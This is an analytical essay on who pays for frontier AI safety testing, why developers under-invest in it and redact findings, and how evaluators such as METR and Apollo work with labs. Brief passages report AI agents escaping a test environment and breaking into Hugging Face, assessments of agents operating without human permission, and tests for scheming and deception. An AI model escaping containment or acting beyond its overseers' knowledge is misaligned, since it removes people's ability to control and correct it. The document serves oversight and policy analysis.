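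Private motives can also raise the number of developers that test without raising total spending much. Suppose customers insist that B, C, D and E each spend at least $1 million on testing. A then cuts its own budget from $10 million to $6 million, because their $4 million keeps the total at $10 million. If A's customers also insisted that A spend the full $10 million, the total would be $14 million. The example assumes that B's tests are a perfect substitute for A's, which is too strong for tests of a particular model but plausible for a shared set of questions.

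Developers spend money on testing, as TroubleshootingBench and the many private biosecurity evaluations show, but how much they spend is much less clear. Bova and colleagues contrast the large budgets for building better models with "very little investment" in testing for dangerous capabilities, but they give no figures for either. Without figures, nobody can tell whether developers' spending corresponds to 10, 14 or 40 in the example.

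### Time costs more than money

The example includes only the money spent on testing, but a developer may care more about the delay. Bova and colleagues explain that AI products attract users partly because other people already use them, so being first to release can bring a lasting advantage. They add that developers can guess when their rivals will release, which gives them an informal deadline. Both pressures push developers to keep testing short and predictable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also lists races between developers among the factors that make other AI risks worse, because competition pushes developers to release a system before anybody has tested it adequately.

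Delay widens the gap in the example. Suppose every dollar of testing also costs the developer a dollar in lost sales. A then stops at a total of $5 million, because beyond that point another dollar of testing brings it less than the two dollars it costs. Most of the sales A loses go to its rivals, so they are not a loss to the industry, and customers who switch still get a product. If we ignore what customers lose by waiting, the best total for everyone is still close to $100 million, and A now buys a twentieth of it.

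Each developer's choice also depends on its rivals' release dates. If every developer tested for an extra month, none would fall behind, but one that did so alone might. Conditional pledges, in which each company promises to wait if the others do, are meant to address this risk.

### What thin testing costs

With too little testing, people find out about a danger late or never. Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of how the delay depends on testing effort. They place all dangerous capabilities on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their illustrations, and AI systems move up it by one point per time step. A threshold at 5 marks the level that people want to know about. Evaluators see only the highest level that any test has detected, so their estimate is a lower bound on a system's true level.

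Each part of the scale has a *test sensitivity*, *r*, which is higher where there are more and better tests. If *r* is constant, the probability that the tests have still missed the crossing when systems reach level *y* is

P(missed) = e^(−*r* × (*y* − 5))

With *r* at 0.5, there is a 61% chance that nobody has noticed when systems are one point past the threshold, and a 37% chance at two points. With *r* at 2, these chances fall to 14% and 2%. Quadrupling the sensitivity also cuts the average delay before detection from about 1.5 steps to 0.5. If each step is a new model, the weaker tests typically miss at least one dangerous model before detecting the danger.

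Both sets of tests usually detect the crossing eventually. Even the weaker set has only about an 8% chance of missing it before systems reach the top of the scale, because testing continues at the same rate throughout. Bova and colleagues also consider what happens if evaluators run out of money to build tests for the more severe dangers, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of missing the crossing then rises to about 40% for the weaker set and 10% for the stronger one. If the threshold lies above level 6, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time.

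If evaluators test thoroughly above level 6 of the scale and hardly at all below it, they have little idea how dangerous systems are becoming as the threshold approaches. They may still detect the crossing about one step later than they would have with good testing throughout, but governments and developers will have had no warning and no time to prepare. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the level systems have now reached and tests for more severe dangers.

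In the simulation, competing developers invest heavily in tests early on, then cut back as the rewards for releasing quickly grow. The early tests keep working for a while, and the estimate of danger gets more accurate. Once systems outgrow those tests, the estimate falls far behind the actual danger just after the threshold, and the chance of detecting the crossing becomes very small. An outside observer would see the tests work for several years and conclude that they were adequate. Starting late is also expensive, because evaluators have to build more tests in less time, with fewer past results to work from.

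The effect of free-riding on detection can be roughly estimated by assuming that each $1 million buys 0.05 of test sensitivity. The number is illustrative, but Bova and colleagues also use a straight-line relationship between resources and sensitivity. A's $10 million then buys a sensitivity of 0.5, which leaves a 61% chance that systems get one point past the threshold unnoticed. The $20 million that the developers would choose together buys 1 and lowers that chance to 37%. The $100 million that suits everyone buys 5 and lowers it to less than 1%.

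Bova and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers come from a simplified model. It places all dangers on one scale, but a real AI system could be very good at hacking and poor at virology. It also assumes that tests never produce false alarms, which makes more testing look better than it is. Bova and colleagues considered how to fit the model to evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, but concluded that the sensitivity of real tests would be hard to infer from published results. The model is useful mainly for its general pattern, in which the chance of missing a danger falls exponentially as testing improves and the most important gaps in testing are above the level of today's systems.

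### Is the shortage really one of tests?

Some critics think the field already has enough tests, but that too little happens as a result of them. Leicht, writing around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, pointed out that no country then required models to pass particular tests before release, and that developers' own commitments were often vague. Evaluators seldom recommended for or against a release. They published a worrying result, and the release went ahead. He argues that each time this happens, people get more used to ignoring the next result, and sceptics will be able to say that evaluators worried about o1 too and nothing bad happened.

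Leicht argues that if evaluators' results show that current models are seriously dangerous, evaluators should be publicly demanding that companies stop. If the results show only where the technology is heading, as he believes, then the dramatic coverage is misleading and will make people discount a real warning later. Worried readers also see in a finding that a model can scheme, while unworried readers see that the testers told it to. Leicht would like every evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and to state whether the result concerns this model or future ones. A neutral body could make the recommendation instead of the evaluators.

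Some campaigners for stricter AI laws go further and argue that evaluations do harm. They think tests are worth little until a law stops companies from releasing dangerous models, and that the money and talent spent on tests would do more good in campaigning for such a law. They also object that evaluators accept that a company may proceed until somebody else shows its model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that the model is safe. They add that because evaluators need developers' permission to test, they have a reason to keep quiet about what they think of those developers.

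Defenders of evaluations reply that legislators can much more easily require a test that exists than one that somebody still has to invent. A ban on dangerous models would also need some way to decide which models are dangerous. This seems right to me and supports building good tests, but it leaves open how much of the field's effort should go to them before any law exists.

Suppose a dangerous finding leads to action only one time in ten, so that every weight in the five-developer example shrinks to a tenth. A then spends $1 million, and the best amount for everyone is $10 million. Developers still buy a tenth of the testing they should, but the loss from the shortfall drops from about $140 million to $14 million. The critics are therefore right that extra tests are worth much less when nobody acts on them. But the shortfall remains, and any rule that made action more likely would increase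 the loss from it.

Bova and colleagues list a similar problem among the barriers to good testing. A company facing a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then design new tests to justify the dismissal. This would be a success in their detection model, since the tests detected the danger on time.

Test results sometimes change what a developer does, as when OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026. That is a more tangible consequence than Leicht had seen when he wrote. But OpenAI was applying its own rules, which it can change.

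Binding consequences could even reduce testing if testing stayed voluntary. A developer that must postpone a release after a bad result has a reason not to search thoroughly for one. If this risk halved the benefit A expects from each extra dollar of testing, A would spend $5 million instead of $10 million, and it would probably cut the most thorough tests first.

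## Why do developers keep methods and findings to themselves?

The five-developer example assumed that the other four could use whatever testing A bought. But A can prevent free-riding by keeping its methods and findings private. If all five developers kept everything secret, each would have to buy its own testing: $10 million for A, $4 million each for B and C, and $1 million each for D and E. The total of $20 million is as much as they would spend under a perfect agreement, but each could use only the testing it had paid for. Their combined net benefit would be $14.1 million, compared with $36.1 million when A paid for everything and shared it. A would be no better off, and the other four would be worse off.

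The example slightly overstates the loss, because the others are still safer if A acts on findings it keeps private. It also gives A no motive for secrecy, because it ignores what a rival could do with a detailed result.

### What a detailed result gives away

A full report on an evaluation would include the questions, the prompts and software the testers used, the scores, and transcripts of what the model did. Rivals and attackers would mostly want different parts of it.

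| Detail | Use to a rival | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of unreleased models | Shows how far ahead the developer is and hints at its next release | Little until the release |
| Computing power and training methods | Helps it train an equally capable model | Little, unless the attacker can train large models |
| Prompts and software that brought out an ability | Can go into its own products | Shows how to get the same help from the model |
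| Requests that got past the safeguards | Some, if its safeguards work in a similar way | Shows what to ask |
| Live test questions | Can end up in its training data | Some describe dangerous steps |

Even a heavily edited report can reveal a lot about unreleased models. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Drawing on that assessment, the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic had three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and had finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. A competitor could use these dates to work out how often Anthropic trains a new model and plan its own releases accordingly.

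Some deletions matter much less to readers. Lucas Sato, who worked on METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, listed in an online comment what METR had removed from the public version, including details of a checklist of assurances, some context about an interim report, and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. He did not explain why each item was sensitive, but a rival could probably use long reasoning traces to learn something about how OpenAI trains its models, or to train its own model.

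Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. The two reasons differ in who could see the material in confidence. A developer worried only about attackers has no reason to hide its elicitation methods from a rival's safety team, while one worried about competition would refuse the rival but would lose little by showing the same methods to a government institute. Live test questions are a separate case because the holder has to keep them from every developer, itself included, to avoid contamination.

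Safety rarely justifies keeping a finding from everyone. If a developer discovers that its model can explain a new route to a biological weapon, the people who prepare defences need to know quickly, as Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argued in 2025. Attackers should not have the details, but the developer can brief biosecurity officials without publishing anything.

Commercial secrets are harder to work around because they are often also evidence about risk. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that this was a major sticking point between developers and evaluators. Information about training, for example, helps an evaluator judge how capable the next model will be, but it would also help a competitor build one.

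### Why silence does not always give a developer away

Companies cannot hide bad news for long, according to a well-known argument developed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981).

Suppose each developer has a test result between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely and higher values more reassuring to customers and regulators. A developer can publish its result or stay silent, but it can't lie. If all stay silent, readers assume the average, 50, so every developer with a result above 50 gains by publishing. Readers then infer that the silent developers are all below 50 and lower their estimate to 25, so those above 25 publish too. The estimate falls to 12.5, more developers publish, and so on until only a developer with a result of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Readers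 now take silence to mean the worst possible result, and every developer with a result above 0 discloses it without a law requiring it.

Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, showed that this argument fails when publishing is costly, for example because competitors learn from what a company reveals. Let the cost be *c*, on the same scale as the results. A developer with result *x* is then left with *x* − *c* if it publishes. Suppose everyone below some cut-off *t* stays silent. Readers value a silent developer at the average of that group, *t*/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way, so

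*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*

At a cost of 10, developers with results below 20 stay silent. At a cost of 30, more than half of developers, those with results below 60, stay silent. Once the cost reaches 50, nobody publishes.

When publishing costs 30, the silent group includes developers with fairly good results. A developer with a result of 55 would be left with 25 if it published, but readers value it at 30 if it says nothing, so it stays silent. Readers then cannot tell it from a developer with a result of 5. A regulator would often be wrong to treat silence as an admission of danger, but would miss the worst cases if it ignored silence.

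Publishing a careful evaluation probably also helps rivals more than publishing a crude one. A rival learns very little from a score on a multiple-choice test but could learn a great deal from a full account of how testers got a model to find new software flaws. If so, developers will publish plenty of simple scores and hold back the details of the tests from which governments would learn most.

Outsiders may also not know whether a developer has a result to hide. According to Transformer, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. For weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested its model for dangerous capabilities. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that such doubt protects companies with bad results even when publishing costs nothing.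 If readers in the example think there is a one in four chance that a developer never ran the test, developers with results below about 33 can stay silent, because half of the silent developers never ran it.

A developer's audiences may disagree about whether the result of a dangerous capability evaluation is good news, since a score that worries a regulator can impress an investor. The developer may therefore want to publish a frightening headline and withhold the details, or do the opposite, depending on whose opinion matters most to it at the time.

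### What rivals do when they learn how close they are

Rivals may change their behaviour after seeing a result even if they learn no techniques from it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that compete to build a powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger rises as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

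In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that information makes a race safer when competitors learn that they are far apart, because cutting corners would not change who wins, but more dangerous when they learn that they are close. As the race becomes more decisive, meaning that a small lead is more likely to decide who wins, the harm from discovering a close race eventually outweighs the benefit of discovering a wide gap.

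A simple example shows that publishing can make the race either safer or more dangerous. Suppose two developers are equally likely to be close together or far apart. Skipping a test would change who wins half the time if they are close and never if they are far apart, so a developer that doesn't know the gap sees a 25% chance that skipping would change the winner. If skipping is worth it only when that chance is above 30%, developers that don't know the gap will always test, while those that know it will skip the test whenever they are close. Publishing the gap then makes the race more dangerous. But if skipping is worth it whenever the chance is above 20%, developers that don't know the gap will always skip the test. Publishing the gap then makes the race safer, because developers will test when they are far apart, which is half the time.

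These models support some caution about announcing exactly how capable an unreleased AI model is. But they give no reason to hide a scoring rubric or a better way of recruiting novices for an uplift study, because a rival couldn't learn from either how far behind it is.

### What METR could publish about four companies

Between February and March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

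Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to private information about how its staff used AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies saw a week before publication but had no right to approve. This was an improvement for METR, which had previously needed company approval for some of its evaluation reports.

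In exchange, METR let any company leave silently any time before approving the use of its private information. This creates the problem Dye described. If a fifth company had joined, disliked METR's findings and dropped out, readers would have seen the same report on four companies. Outsiders can't tell whether an absent company refused to take part, left halfway through or was never invited.

The companies could also remove or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it judged the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that this judgment was subjective. It reported that, apart from the exceptions it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

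METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the work. It was fairly reluctant to contest redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary good practice, but METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, which had a greater downside. The argument that silence reveals bad news depends on readers comparing companies and thinking less of those that look worse, so a report that avoids comparisons puts little pressure on any of them. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

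METR was more critical of a report that Anthropic published in February on the risks of its models. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report's section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic's conclusion may still be right, but people who read only its report would have had less reason to doubt it. Anthropic let METR see private material and then criticise the report in public. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the private material behind METR's reviews, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, an internal review and details of the survey.

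### Anthropic's terms and the November report

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies at first sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

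On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes these as categories that Anthropic may redact, and includes only certain details of the architecture. METR can't warn readers that missing material mattered if it was never allowed to see it.

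Most evaluators will get less access than METR. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which wrote the virology questions that several developers use, is at this level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. The evaluator with the most relevant expertise on biological catastrophe therefore has weaker publication rights than METR. Anthropic may have a good reason for this, since biology findings are especially hazardous to share, but requiring approval also lets the company block findings that are merely embarrassing.

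In November, METR published a report on Anthropic based on separate, earlier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) recounts that from August 12 to October 29, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Nobody tested a model on hacking or virology, so this was not a dangerous capability evaluation in the narrow sense, but it raised the same problem of how to disclose evidence about an unreleased system. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

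METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted material. The public version included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

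The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of computing power or data. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) METR saw no convincing evidence that a bottleneck would slow Anthropic down significantly within 12 months, but said that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might be missing something. Because of the redaction, outside experts on chips or data cannot check the part of the report that matters most for predicting what happens next.

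Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what is driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off that the company was still weighing, though he thought it had made the right decision. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

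His argument is plausible. If a new way of using AI in research has doubled the pace at Anthropic, describing it publicly could speed up every competitor, including the least careful. But the same argument would justify hiding almost any valuable research technique, and Anthropic was preparing to go public that same month. A company would delete the same passages whether it cared only about its lead or only about safety, so we can't tell from the redactions which motive mattered more.

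The redactions keep rivals from copying Anthropic's techniques, but rivals can still read in the public report that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as before. The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests that in a close race, this knowledge alone may push them to hurry. Publishing the speedup was probably still worthwhile, because governments otherwise have very little independent evidence about how fast AI is improving inside companies.

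METR's access also let it correct the public record. After reading both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, it said that the public one understated the acceleration overall. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the gap in more detail. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private one, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The two versions don't strictly contradict each other, but the public wording would lead most readers to imagine a factor well below two.

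### OpenAI's dismissals and its agreements with assessors

Evaluators learn a lot from talking to a developer's staff, who know which results to distrust and which experiments nobody wrote up. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI then let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation.

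On October 1 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. They were Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that.

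The researchers gave their own account a week later, reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without details or anything in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety overseers, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*.

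OpenAI replied on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, along with a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

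Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. The researchers may be right about OpenAI's motives, but they are inferring them. OpenAI hasn't said what the breach was, though it may have had good grounds. Its silence proves little, because an employer can have legitimate reasons not to discuss a dismissal.

The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. An employee who helps an outside evaluator gets only a tiny part of the public benefit but bears the whole risk of losing their job, so the public goods problem applies to individuals too. If the rules are vague, a cautious employee will also avoid conversations that OpenAI would have allowed. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations,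 but clear written rules would reassure them more.

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see versions of models saved during training, source code, training and test data, and technical documentation, and may talk to researchers. The initial work focuses on whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's safeguards work, so it will do little to extend testing for hacking or virology. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns.

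Apollo has described its terms in the most detail, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, including a list of questions they could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

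Apollo's terms are stricter about what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections, but if an engineer tells Apollo something that management disputes, readers may never hear it.

However, Apollo can announce that OpenAI has declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions. METR's four-company pilot let companies withdraw without readers knowing. Here, readers would see the refusal and could treat it as a warning, much as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. The warning would still be ambiguous, since OpenAI might refuse because the claim was false, damaging or a trade secret.

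Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to embed evaluators with employee-level access. Apollo, for instance, will get only selected models and relevant training data. An evaluator that sees only what the developer considers relevant may miss a problem the developer hasn't noticed.

### How much can a trusted outsider do?

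Verrecchia's model can give a rough estimate of the value of having an outsider publish conclusions without the evidence. Suppose that publishing all the evidence costs a developer 30, as before, while letting an evaluator publish only its conclusion costs 5. If readers trust the evaluator completely, every developer with a result above 10 will agree to publication, compared with only those above 60 when they must reveal everything.

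Readers may not trust the evaluator completely, though. If they give its conclusion a probability *p* of being reliable, and otherwise treat the developer as if it had stayed silent, the cut-off becomes 2 × 5/*p*. It is 20 if *p* is one half, and reaches 60 only when *p* falls to one in six. Even a moderately trusted evaluator would therefore lead developers to disclose far more results than a demand for full evidence would. But in this example the developer can't choose a friendlier evaluator, and the evaluator never makes a mistake that another expert would have caught.

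Company auditors similarly publish an opinion on a firm's accounts without publishing its ledgers. But auditors follow detailed public standards, and in the United States an oversight board inspects their work. Nobody has a comparable right to inspect METR's work. METR's reputation rests mainly on its record, which includes public criticism of Anthropic's reports, and on its policy of not taking payment from the companies it assesses. Those are good reasons to trust its honesty, but they don't guarantee that it interpreted the evidence correctly. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. It also thought the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

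A second qualified reader, such as a government institute or another evaluator, could read METR's full 100 pages under the same confidentiality rules and say publicly whether it agreed. Competitors would learn almost nothing more, and Anthropic would show that it made the redactions to keep information from them, not to avoid scrutiny. The second reader would need to be independent of both METR and Anthropic, since evaluators who share staff and methods are likely to make the same mistakes.

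Trust does much less to spread methods. METR's conclusion is a public good, because any government can now plan for faster progress at Anthropic. But only METR and Anthropic know how METR reached it and which measurements were most informative. Unless METR did the job itself, an evaluator making the same assessment at Google would have to work out much of this again. If an evaluator found a better way to elicit hacking ability from a model but could publish only the score, other developers would learn that they should worry, but not how to test their own models.

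Redactions could also expire. Once Anthropic has released several better models, details of how it trained Model 2 will be worth much less to rivals, but other evaluators could still learn from how METR used them. An agreement could require the developer to publish commercially sensitive material after, say, 18 months unless it gave the evaluator a reason not to. Instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards or completing a difficult step in virology may stay dangerous for much longer, so the agreement would have to record at the start whether each redaction was made for commercial or safety reasons.

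## How much testing is paid for twice, and is that waste?

If evaluators at Google have to work out for themselves what METR learned at Anthropic, the field pays for the same work twice. *Duplication* here means paying to build a method that already exists. It doesn't include running an existing method on a new model, because last year's score doesn't show what this year's model can do. It also doesn't include repeating a test on the same model to check the result. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lists confirming evaluations as one use of outside assessment.

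Some testing is only partly duplicated. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench overlaps with SecureBio's virology questions, and OpenAI paid again for work such as designing the question format and recruiting experts. But its test covers more of biology, and OpenAI controls the questions.

### Counting evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traces each evaluation in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68%, or about 350, were internal. There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared in several developers' cards.

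The 68% figure shows who did the testing, not who built the method, so it doesn't measure duplication. Two developers could each report ten internal biology tests whether they both ran the same ten public benchmarks or each wrote ten sets of questions on the same topics. In the first case nobody built anything twice, but in the second the field may have paid for ten sets it didn't need. A developer that builds one test and runs it on five successive models could also add five evaluations to the count.

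There could also be more duplication than the cards suggest, because developers don't have to report every test they build. The researchers acknowledge that they can see only what evaluators and funders disclose. To measure duplication, they would need to know who built each method, what it cost, and whether the developer could have used an existing one instead. Developers keep much of this private, so outsiders can't currently tell how much of their testing budget goes to rebuilding methods that already exist.

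The mapping is better evidence about outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes the private evaluators as a small number of specialists. When developers share evaluators, they duplicate less testing, but any mistake in an evaluator's methods then affects all its clients.

### Separate uplift studies in biology

Biology is a good place to look for duplication because tests are expensive to build and several developers worry about the same danger. These developers use different mixes of tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of the biological risk evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's.

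Uplift studies cost more than question sets because they need human participants. OpenAI ran one in 2024 with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use GPT-4. OpenAI then scored their written answers about the steps of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

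Anthropic has run several of its own trials. In a 2025 trial, PhD-level biologists with access to Claude Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task as those with only the internet. In a 33-person trial reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), people with AI help scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for the others, though no plan was fully viable.

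Studies in which people do the laboratory work themselves are rarer. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers asked Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no lab experience to make bacteria produce a harmless test molecule. The study had only about ten participants, and the researchers warn that such work can take months to plan and run. Anthropic and AISI have also done small or short studies of this kind.

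These studies overlap in purpose, but their results are hard to combine. A gain of 0.88 points on OpenAI's scale can't be compared with a factor of 1.97 on Anthropic's, because the participants, tasks and scoring all differed. If the two companies had used the same tasks and scoring, Anthropic's trial would have shown how much more a newer model helps than GPT-4 did, so the field lost information as well as money.

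### One trial for several developers

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested models from three developers in a single trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. The people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

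The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI help did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. An analysis that the researchers added after seeing the data estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it can't distinguish a modest effect from none.

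The Frontier Model Forum, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped design and run it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, which is a possible conflict of interest because the Forum's members sell the models. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. They also registered their main measure and analysis plan before they knew which group had done better, so a funder could not easily have pushed them to choose more convenient ones.

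The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its co-authors (METR, 2026). By comparison, SecureBio's virology questions cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, a set of biology research benchmarks, $2.9 million. The LAB-Bench figure matches a grant of $2,946,250 in Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*. Adding to an existing method can be much cheaper. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* lists a $37,000 grant for a study of how groups of experts do on SecureBio's virology questions.

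If five developers each ran their own trial of this size, they would spend $9.5 million in total, $7.6 million of it on repeating the first trial's set-up and recruitment. The repeated staff time may matter more. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, so five trials would take at least 20 person-years of skilled labour. The METR post argues that talent, especially for running operations, is a bigger barrier than money.

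No developer appears to have duplicated a trial on this scale yet. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes this trial as the only uplift study so far that is large enough. Developers have paid for smaller studies themselves, and small separate studies can use participants poorly even when each is cheap.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, so they planned for about 75 people per group, which gave the trial a 90% chance of detecting that difference. If three developers had split the participants into three trials with 25 people per group, each trial would have had only about a 50% chance. The developers could recover the lost power by combining their data, but only if they had used the same tasks and scoring.

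A shared trial can also reduce the number of participants when developers want a separate result for each model. Three separate trials with 75 people per group need 450 participants, because each has its own internet-only group. One trial with three AI groups and a single internet-only group needs 300. But if chance puts unusually skilled people in the internet-only group, all three models will look less helpful than they are.

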